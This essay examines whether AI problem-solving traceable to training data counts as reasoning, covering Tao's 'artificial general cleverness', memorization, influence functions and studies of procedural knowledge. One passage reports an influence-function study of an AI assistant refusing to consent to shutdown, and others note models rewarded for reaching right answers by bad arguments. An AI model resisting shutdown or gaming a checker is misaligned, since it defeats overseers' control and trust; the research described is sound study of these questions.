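# Does a solution traceable to training data count as reasoning? Tracing, mechanism and understanding in AI problem-solving

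## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that developers train on very large collections of writing to produce text. By 2026 they could solve problems in mathematics, science and programming that take human experts days or longer. Some people think a model reasons when it works out a solution, while others think it recombines methods from its training texts, which they don't count as reasoning however good the results are.

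The mathematician Terence Tao summarised the sceptical view in a December 2025 post on the social network Mastodon. He doubted that current tools could reach genuine "artificial general intelligence" and proposed that something weaker was arriving, "artificial general cleverness", which he defined as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. He wrote that these means may be stochastic (involving chance) or the product of brute force (trying very many possibilities). They may also be "ungrounded" or "fallible", and either uninterpretable or traceable to "similar tricks" in the AI's training data. He concluded that solutions reached in such ways do not come from true intelligence.

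Tao still thinks the tools are useful. In the same post he wrote that they succeed at a widening range of tasks, particularly when strict checking removes bad attempts, and at scales no individual could manage. They struck him as both impressive and disappointing, like a magic trick, where awe can fade or turn into technical respect once one learns how it was done. Cleverness and intelligence go together to some degree in people, but Tao thinks they don't in AI tools, and he suggests treating the tools as random generators of sometimes clever, often useful output.

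The exact wording of Tao's list matters and is easily lost. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label*, a news report on the post, reduced the list to randomness, computing power and training data. This omits "uninterpretable", one of the two alternatives in Tao's either-or. Tao also hedged every item with "may", and he did not define intelligence, for which there was no agreed definition. The researcher Hector Zenil, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), remarked that even the common definitions of general intelligence are not widely accepted.

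### What Tao has said since

In *Terence Tao*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Tao for an example of intelligence that is not just cleverness. Tao described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One of them has a promising idea. They test it, it fails, they modify it, and over time they map out what works and what doesn't until they find a path. Tao thought current AI tools were different, and compared them to jumping machines let loose at night in a mountain range full of walls of unknown height. They can jump two metres, higher than any human, so they clear some walls that nobody had cleared before. But they can't reach a handhold partway up, stay there, pull other people up and jump again. Tao also said that in a new session the model retains nothing from what it just did.

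This is a different test from the one in the December post. Two people could build a solution out of partial results using only textbook tricks, and a lucky jump could land on a trick that nobody has seen. The interview therefore adds a second reason for withholding the word "intelligence" but barely affects the one about traceability. Tao did touch on traceability when he told Patel that AI tools were getting very good at trying all the standard techniques on a problem, but he added that human mathematicians start the same way. He saw a gap between them at the next stage, when the standard techniques run out and someone has to invent a new one.

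In the same month, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that they expected AI to help greatly with deep conjectures soon, but would still hesitate to call this help genuinely intelligent thought. They also objected to a double standard. People sometimes succeed through random word association and rote memory too, and observers excuse this in people but call a model that does it a "stochastic parrot", a dismissive name for a program that strings words together without understanding them. They placed human and artificial intelligence in one category, much as Copernicus placed the Earth among the planets. That is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the December post. Tao drew the same comparison himself in the Patel interview, so the tension is hard to attribute to his co-author, Tanya Klowden, who works on the study of art.

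Tao has plainly revised his view of what the tools can do. Chris Nicholson (2026), in *Terence Tao*, contrasted Tao's verdict of September 2024, when using a model felt like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", with his statement in March 2026 that current models were "ready for primetime". That spring, Klowden and Tao still considered deep conjectures out of reach of a fully autonomous AI. By September, Tao (2026) had published, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, which states that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics.

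None of these statements retracts the December claim about intelligence. In his August essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) set aside the dispute over capability and asked what mathematicians want from their subject. He still used the word "ungrounded", but this time he explained that generative AI optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output rather than the property that the appearance is supposed to indicate. He also called the tools quite opaque about their own problem-solving. In *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, an autumn 2026 interview in Prospect, he worried that AI can produce answers "without any understanding of where the answers come from". It is unclear whether he meant the model's understanding or ours. Tao probably now considers the tools much more powerful than he did, is only a little less reluctant to use the word "intelligence", and pays more attention to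 how the work proceeds and what people learn from it.

### How a language model is trained and how it answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, typically with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the computation again. A long answer takes thousands of these picks, and their randomness is one sense in which the output is stochastic. The computation consists of many multiplications and additions, arranged in layers. Its adjustable numbers are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

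The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the model text and score its prediction at each token. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers don't write in rules for adding numbers or solving equations, so if something like a rule develops, it does so because it made the text easier to predict.

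After training, the model has its weights but no library of texts to look things up in. Each training document changed the weights slightly, and those changes are mixed with the changes from every other document, so nobody can tell where a given answer came from just by inspecting the weights. The model can still reproduce some passages word for word. This is a case of memorization, which means storing particular training examples, so that the output depends on having seen them. Generalization means succeeding on problems that were not in the training data.

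After pretraining, models go through a stage of trial and error called reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a problem with a known answer and let it make, say, sixteen attempts. A program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this well because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains. Models started from a low level. According to the same article, in about 2021 an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, and children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

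Reinforcement learning complicates two items on Tao's list. It makes "ungrounded" less apt for checkable problems, because the model's reward depends on the answer being right, so it no longer learns only from what good answers look like. The word still isn't wrong, because if the program checks only the final number, a bad argument that happens to reach it gets the full reward. Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear what it means to trace a method to the training data, because the method's history now includes the model's own earlier attempts as well as texts that people wrote.

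Models trained like this usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. The steps help because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so later steps can use earlier results. The chain of thought may not be a record of how the model got its answer, even though it looks like one. An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, and a chain of thought can be correct in every line without being faithful.

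An answer can also be checked outside the model, after it is finished. For a numerical problem, a program compares two numbers. For a proof, mathematicians can use a proof assistant such as Lean, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes as a language for writing arguments in a form that a computer can check. A good checker makes even an unreliable solver useful. Tao told Patel that systematic trials of AI tools on the Erdős problems, about 1,100 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, gave a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem. Across the whole list, that would mean about 11 to 22 solutions among more than a thousand failures that may look just as convincing. Tao's rule of thumb, reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, is therefore that the amount of AI one can profitably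 use is roughly proportional to how strict the verification is.

A proof checker can only check the formal statement and proof it is given. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI trying to settle Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version carelessly allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes it, and the computer will certify the refutation. Even a flawless certificate contains no information about how the model found the proof.

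To find out how a model produces an answer, researchers have to look at its internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes a text. A feature is a pattern in this activity that stands for something recognizable, such as "a number ending in 6". A circuit is a set of connected model parts that carry out an identifiable step, such as working out the last digit of a sum. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activity or the weights to test whether the output changes as the researchers' explanation predicts. If they suppress the supposed "ending in 6" feature while the model adds 26 and 47, and the model still answers 73 as confidently as before, that is evidence against their explanation.

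### Origin, mechanism and reach

A pupil sees the equation 3*x* + 5 = 20 and correctly answers that *x* is 5. Her textbook has a rule for solving such equations by subtracting the constant from both sides, then dividing by the number in front of *x*. We can ask about the origin, mechanism and reach of her success. The origin is where her method came from. The mechanism is what she does to get from the equation to the answer. The reach is the range of other equations, including unfamiliar ones, on which the same method would work.

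Suppose we are certain that everything she knows about equations came from that one page. She may have memorized the page's worked example, which happens to be this equation. She may apply the two steps of the rule. Or she may have forgotten the steps, remembered only that *x* is a number that makes the two sides equal, and tried 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn. Her answer comes from the page in all three cases, but the methods give different results if the 20 is changed to 21. The memorized example no longer gives her an answer, while the rule gives her 16/3. Trying whole numbers fails because 5 is too small and 6 is too big.

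Knowing the mechanism doesn't tell us where the method came from either. A teacher who watches a student subtract 5 and divide by 3 can't tell whether she got the rule from the book, got it from an older brother, or worked it out herself by thinking about a pair of scales, because her written working would be the same in each case.

Thirty correct answers in a row would be good evidence that she hasn't just memorized one example. But if all thirty solutions are small whole numbers, they fit trial and error as well as they fit the rule. Solving a wide range of problems is also weak evidence of originality. The textbook rule solves every equation of the form *ax* + *b* = *c* in which *a* is not zero, and almost none of those infinitely many equations have ever been written down. A more respectable method doesn't always solve more problems, either. The rule doesn't work on *x*² + 5*x* = 6, while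 trying whole numbers from 1 upward finds a solution at the first attempt.

Evidence about one of the three questions is often evidence about another, though it rarely settles the matter alone. If we know that the pupil only tries whole numbers, we can predict that she will fail on 21, and if we see her get 16/3, we can rule out that she only tries whole numbers.

Tao's sentence mixes all three. "Stochastic" and "brute force" describe a mechanism. The broad classes of problems and the success rate he grants the tools concern reach. "Traceable" is about origin, and people use it for at least three kinds of link between an answer and the training data: matching text, a causal influence of particular documents on the output, or merely a shared method. Tao's phrase "similar tricks" fits the shared method best. A trick in this sense is a reusable way of solving problems of a certain kind, like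 the pupil's rule, rather than a stored answer to one problem, like the 5 she might have learned by heart.

"Uninterpretable" is also ambiguous because it can apply to either the computation inside the model or the output. People may be unable to follow the computation even when the answer is a clear half-page proof. The output can be hard to follow too, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an AI model produced in November 2026. That proof runs to 17 million lines of code, or about 250,000 pages, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, and in December experts were still trying to make sense of it.

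## Ways to trace an answer back to training data

An AI's answer can be traced to its training data through matching text, the influence of particular documents or a shared method. A document had influence if a model trained without it would have given a different answer, or the same answer with less confidence.

Any of these links can exist without the others. A German page that solves 7*y* − 4 = 10 by adding 4 and dividing by 7 uses much the same method as an English solution of 3*x* + 5 = 20, but a search for matching words would not connect them. The German page may also have made no difference to the model, which had ten thousand similar pages to learn from. Researchers have good tools for finding matching text and disputed ones for estimating influence, but no standard tool for identifying a shared method, so someone has to read the document and judge. This is a problem because Tao's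 claim is mainly about shared methods.

### Matching text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo family of models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for searching that data, which for the version with 32 billion weights comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system takes a finished answer and finds the longest runs of tokens in it that occur verbatim in the data. A run can't cross the end of a sentence or line, and it must begin and end with whole words.

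Most answers contain many such runs, and most of them are uninteresting. OLMoTrace therefore calculates how improbable each run would be if its tokens occurred independently at their usual frequencies, and keeps the most improbable, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary.

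In one of the examples, OLMo correctly solved a counting problem from the AIME, an American high-school math competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution verbatim in the data from the later stages of training. In that line, OLMo calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10. It's hard to conclude much from this, because anyone who understood the formula would write nearly the same line, and the match covers only the calculation, not the decision to use it. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

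A search for exact wording also misses many altered copies. If a model copies a program and renames the variables, every new name breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed parts. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 percentage points on a measure of how high the true source ranks. This kind of search would presumably miss a proof that reuses an old argument in new notation, too. The search needs the complete training data, which most leading developers don't release, so outsiders can't run it on the models that have solved famous problems.

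### Reciting a text and depending on it

One definition of memorization is based on recitation and another on retraining, and the same text can meet one but not the other. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) uses the recitation definition. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it directly follows some *k*-token passage in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that passage, with the most probable next token chosen at every step. Suppose the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

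Whether an extraction attempt succeeds depends partly on the rest of the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) describes tests that put different kinds of text, or none, before the passage. Models recited some strings in every condition and others only in some, so a failed extraction attempt doesn't prove that a text left no trace in the model.

A model's ability to recite a text doesn't prove that the exact text was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some had near-duplicates that the filter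 had missed, and others were patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the filter also removed passages that overlapped only partly, the models completed about 1%, which suggests that close variants in the data explained most of the 40%.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used the definition based on retraining:

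mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

Accuracy here means the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate these averages, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used for every document.

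An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that had not. Two nearly identical financial notices, each announcing new options on a company's shares, scored about 0.036. They show that a text can match an answer and still have almost no influence on it. If a model writes that investors in some company "saw new options become available today", a search will find the notice, but deleting it from the training data would hardly have changed the model's output, because the data contained many others built from the same template. Some garbled documents also scored low, but for a different reason: even the models trained on them never learned them.

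*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses this definition, and for small models it is probably the cleanest test available. However, training 400 copies of a leading model is impractical.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of retraining a model without actually retraining it. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adopted it for neural networks in 2017.

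The loss on a document is the total penalty for the model's predictions of the document's tokens. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all documents. We can picture the average loss as a landscape and the trained model as a ball at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level. Suppose we give one document slightly more weight in the average. The ground under the ball tilts towards weights that predict this document better, and the ball rolls until the rising side of the valley stops it. It rolls further if the document tilts the ground more strongly or the valley is wider. We then work out how much this change in the weights changes the model's answer.

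Written as a formula, the influence of a training document *x* on some output of the model is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- θ (theta) is the list of all the model's weights after training.
- f(θ) is the output we care about, typically the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.
- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of f, a list with one number per weight, showing how fast f rises as that weight increases. The raised T means that we multiply this list entry by entry with the list to its right and add up the products.
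- L(x, θ) is the loss on document *x*, and ∇L(x, θ) is its gradient. This is the tilt.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves in every direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a tilt into a distance.
- The minus sign is there because the ball rolls downhill.

The result is a rate of change per unit of extra weight. Each of the *N* training documents has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so we multiply the rate by 1/*N* to estimate the effect of adding a second copy of *x*, and by −1/*N* to estimate the effect of removing *x*.

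Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the model has a single weight θ, which is its guess for any number. The loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, so the trained model guesses 5. We can use the influence of the 9 to estimate the guess without it. The gradient of the loss on 9 is θ − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1, so H⁻¹ is 1. The output is the guess itself, so ∇f is 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. Since the 9 is one of three examples, removing it should change the guess by −4/3, from 5 to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3.

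| Number removed | Influence estimate of the new guess | Guess after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| 9 | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Every estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the formula extends the slope at the starting point in a straight line, while the true guess moves faster and faster as the 9 loses weight. With *N* numbers, the estimated change is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true one, which is two thirds here and nearly all of it with a million numbers. The estimates also rank the three numbers correctly by importance, which is enough for many purposes.

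### From three numbers to billions of weights

When a model learns a mean, its training error has a single low point, and training ends exactly there. A neural network's error has more than one low point, and training doesn't end exactly at any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose error has a single low point, but poorly for neural networks.

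They found five causes, three of which explained most of the mismatch. Retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different minimum of the loss, while the formula only covers weights near the present ones. Practical versions of the formula include a damping term, which keeps the weights near their present values. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from extra training rather than the missing example. The straight-line approximation, which caused all of the error in the table above, mattered far less for most networks.

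Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate how the finished model would change if we pushed it to do better or worse on one example while keeping its other predictions close to what they are now. This is different from estimating what would happen if we retrained the model without that example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise treats a score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct forecast of retraining without it.

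In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) expected their estimates to miss abrupt changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Suppose that thousands of worked sums together led a model to develop a circuit for carrying digits. A formula that uses only the neighbourhood of the finished weights might not identify those sums as especially influential, although they are the examples we would want to find when asking whether the model reasons.

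The calculation is also very large. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store, and inverting it would be harder still. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature with two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the error signals at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. A correction step then measures the curvature directly along each of the million directions that the small tables define.

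Each document needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for a whole training corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. One shortcut is to consider only the 10,000 documents that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer. This takes little compute, but it discards documents that resemble the answer in idea but not in wording. The alternative is to take an unfiltered sample and process many questions in one pass. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, fitting EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and scoring 5 million, each 512 tokens long. They concluded that models answer simple mathematical questions by drawing on documents that demonstrate procedures. Such a sample can show what kind of document tends to matter, but it may miss the most influential one. Both teams scored only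 pretraining documents, so they couldn't trace anything that a model picked up later, for instance from its own attempts during reinforcement learning.

Software has since made these methods easier to run on large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used four graphics processors to run several of them on a model with 110 billion weights. But their speed tests scored only 512 training sequences per run, so the amount of training data is now probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the model.

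Even with these shortcuts, influence functions can find links that a text search would miss. Grosse and colleagues studied a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and writes that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 training passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared little wording with the answer. The first was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

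### How well the estimates hold up

There is no single answer to what a model would have said without a given document, because training starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, point out that, with existing methods, the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, suggest asking how a document changes the distribution of models that training might produce. In a small curve-fitting task, they found that removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate such changes in the distribution even when the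 loss landscape has many valleys. This result justifies influence functions better than their original derivation did, but it also means that a score from a single run is only one draw from a distribution.

Replaying the same run with one example missing from a single update takes chance out of the comparison. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such replays to test methods that follow training step by step instead of looking only at the final weights. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the examples in the right order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Existing estimates assumed a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use, and reached only 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Correcting this mismatch raised the range to 0.73 to 0.84. For a model with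 a billion weights, the range was 0.16 to 0.33 before the correction and 0.28 to 0.67 after it. The estimates were most accurate when each update was small and few updates remained until the end of training. Pretraining involves a very large number of updates, so I would be surprised if estimates for early pretraining documents were this good.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran the most direct test so far of whether high-scoring documents are the ones that matter to a model's abilities. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. If a model lost an ability, the removed sentences must have mattered, and a good method should rank them highly. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences, the share of the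 removed type reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. BM25 word matching scored 100% on reflexives, which can be identified by the word itself, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three patterns.

The 35% is only partly a failure of the method. For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences that mention both halves of the fact. In one of the models, two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned just one half, for example Paris without France, and such sentences may still help a model guess the answer. Similarly, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself". Removing the sentences about a fact also did less damage than one might expect. For the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts that the data supported fell only from 20.5%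 to 17.3%. Even for a fact as simple as a capital city, the model's answer often doesn't depend on a small set of sentences.

Different methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models. The methods used gradients, the models' internal activity, a separate model's measure of similar meaning, or shared words. Their rankings of documents agreed moderately within these families and very little between them. For most pairs of methods from different families, the two methods agreed on which of two documents to rank higher less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. This could include a claim that an AI copied its solution, or that it didn't.

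There is some evidence that high scores pick out documents that matter. When Ruis and colleagues removed high-scoring documents from the data for a later stage of training and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging result from an earlier attempt to make a small model less toxic. Deleting the 10% of documents scored as most influential on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Toxic passages had high scores, but so did stray odd words in harmless text and common function words that happened to match.

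### What a high score means

A high influence score is evidence that the finished model's confidence in an answer is sensitive to a training document. It doesn't show that the model copied the document, that the document contains the answer, or that the model would have failed without it. Nor does it show what the model took from the document, since a page of algebra could score highly for its method, its layout or a few of its symbols. Matlin and colleagues treat which data contributed, why they contributed and how they shaped the model's computation as separate questions that need separate evidence.

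Low scores are even easier to misread. Suppose the data again contain the numbers 2, 4 and 9, but with a thousand copies of each. The mean is still 5. Removing a single 9 lowers it by only about 0.001, so every 9 looks irrelevant, but removing all of them lowers it to 3.

The more documents teach a mathematical trick, the less influence each one tends to have, and the standard tricks appear in many textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts. A solution can therefore consist entirely of textbook methods even if every document gets a low influence score. To find out whether a model needed to see a trick, researchers would have to remove every document that uses it and train again, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with grammar. They could do that because a program can pick out sentences with a given grammatical pattern. Mathematical tricks are harder to filter out, because no program can reliably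 find every argument that uses a given trick, and even mathematicians may disagree about whether two proofs use the same one.

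## Retrieved answers and learned procedures

A model that correctly answers (7 − 4) × 7 may have learned how to subtract and multiply. Or it may have memorized 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from its training data and combined them. In that case it retrieved its answer, even if no page contained the whole problem. This is plausible for small numbers, because there are only 210 subtractions with a positive result using whole numbers from 0 to 20, and language models can memorize much longer lists.

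If a model retrieves stored answers, the documents that most influence its response to a problem should contain the answer, and a problem with different numbers should depend on different documents. If it applies a procedure, the same documents should matter for all problems of that kind, whatever their numbers. Ruis and colleagues tested both predictions in their 2024 study of pretraining data. Laura Ruis, the first author, recalls in an online account of the project written with Mozes and colleagues that she had expected to find retrieval.

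### Looking for the answers

The study used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, both trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 math problems. The smaller model got 20 two-step calculations like the one above and 20 problems that asked for the slope of the line through two points. The larger one got the same slope problems and 20 equations like 5*x* + 21 = 91. The team chose types of problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time. The larger model reached 80% on equations only if the solution was positive and the unknown was *x*, rather than *y* or *z*.

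Ruis and colleagues then ranked their sample of 5 million pretraining documents by estimated influence on each answer, including its written-out steps. They searched the top 500 documents of each ranking (the top 0.01%) for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the hits by hand. For math problems, they also counted an answer as present if separate documents together contained all the steps.

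Of the factual questions that the models got right, 55% had their answer in the top 500 documents for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Of the math problems they got right, 7.4% (two problems) did for the smaller model and none did for the larger one. The difference between 55% and 30% doesn't mean much, because the larger model was asked more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

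At least one of the two math hits looks like an accident. The problem was (5 − 3) × 12, and the second most influential document was a worksheet on the order of operations in which 5 − 3 becomes 2 partway through a longer calculation. The same worksheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so it probably mattered for other reasons. By contrast, a pest-control company's page about flies ranked sixth for the question of what to call a housefly larva (a maggot) and never reached the top ten for any other question.

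An answer can't rank high if it isn't in the sample, so the team also searched documents outside the top 500. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found lower-ranked documents that contained the answer to a step. One problem's full answer was split between two documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The models could have drawn on stored answers to arithmetic, but those answers mostly had little influence.

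There is much less evidence for slopes and equations. For the larger model, which was given only these two kinds of problems, the search found only seven documents with the answer to any step, and four of them ranked in the top 0.02%. Its 0% is probably due more to how few answers there were to find than to how the model works.

### The same documents for different numbers

Comparing the rankings with each other gives better evidence for slopes. For each pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of 5 million influence scores. The correlation was 0.89 for two slope problems with different points but the same steps and layout. For pairs of factual questions, it averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one.

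Slope problems are also worded alike, which could explain the correlation. To test this, the team wrote control questions that looked like the real ones but needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?", followed by the usual instruction to think step by step. This question's scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the slope problems, compared with 0.32 among the smaller model's slope problems.

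Layout still had some effect. The correlation between two slope problems fell to 0.55 when the model laid out its steps differently, and two control questions with similar layouts reached 0.38. A stricter test is to count the pairs of problems within a type that correlate more highly than any problem of that type does with any question of another kind. Each type has 20 problems, and so 190 pairs.

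| Model | Type of problem | Pairs above the threshold, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Two-step arithmetic | 84 |
| 7 billion weights | Slopes | 120 |
| 35 billion weights | Slopes | 138 |
| 35 billion weights | Equations | 34 |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the correlations for equations come mainly from superficial similarities. This is a problem for the claim that language models in general learn procedures, because solving a simple equation is a very clear case of using one. The larger model seems to have learned a general method for slopes, but there is little evidence that it did so for equations, which it also solved less robustly.

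The team then read the top documents for the slope problems. They found 20 different documents that gave the method for finding the slope of a line through two points, (*y*₂ − *y*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), 7 in code and 13 as an equation. At least one of these documents was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. The documents, which included a short JavaScript function and a multiple-choice question, were linked to the problems by the method they shared.

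The models sometimes made mistakes when applying the method. For the points (93, 28) and (74, 47), the smaller model correctly computed the ratio 19/−19. It then wrote that it would multiply by −1 to reverse the direction, which makes no sense here, but still gave the right answer, −1.

Some other results are harder to interpret. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, single documents usually had less influence on math answers than on factual ones, which is consistent with the model having learned a method from many sources. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for math than for facts, the opposite of what the team had expected. They suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it. They also admit that the result could be noise, because in the most extreme case the top document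 was unrelated to the problem.

Code was common among the influential documents for math questions, but also among those for the control questions, so that finding is weaker than it looks. For the same question, the two models' influence scores had an average correlation of only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues think this is because the larger model learns different things from the same documents, but the instability of influence scores between training runs might explain the low correlation just as well.

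### Could the decisive documents be missing?

Ruis and colleagues say the models might still retrieve answers to math problems, but from documents so rare that none were in the sample.

They think this is unlikely for three reasons. The top documents were plainly relevant, and the sample contained answers to many steps that were not influential. The correlations between problems of the same type were far too strong to be due to chance. The control questions mostly showed no such correlations.

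The correlations and controls show that the models used something general, but do not rule out other sources. A model could rely on a page about slopes and also on a rare page with the exact answer. Only the low-ranking answers address this possibility directly, and the team found enough of them only for arithmetic, where the evidence is convincing. The height of Everest appeared in four of the ten most influential documents for that question, and 7 − 4 = 3 must be at least as common on the web. If the models had retrieved such subtractions, the sample should have included some of the pages containing them.

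The study has other limits. The math was easy, and the team traced only pretraining data, although the answers came from versions of the models that Cohere had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The calculation also left out attention, the part of a model that moves information from one token to another. Both models predate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning. Ruis and colleagues don't deny that models retrieve answers that appear often enough in training, but they showed that a model can solve simple math problems without retrieving the answers, which many people had doubted.

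### Learning a procedure from its description

*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), which Ruis co-wrote, directly tested whether a model can learn a procedure from its description. The researchers generated new, short Python functions that turn one whole number into another. Because the functions were new, no model could have seen them before. In the first stage of training, the model saw the code of 100 functions along with worked examples of what they do. In the second stage, it saw the code of 100 other functions without examples. It then had to apply the second set of functions to particular numbers without the code in front of it.

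A model with 14 billion weights had no answers to copy for the second set of functions, but it still got 37% right on average. Either stage alone produced little or nothing. So the model could learn a procedure from its description, but only after it had learned from other examples how code relates to results. It was clearly less reliable than when it had the code in its prompt.

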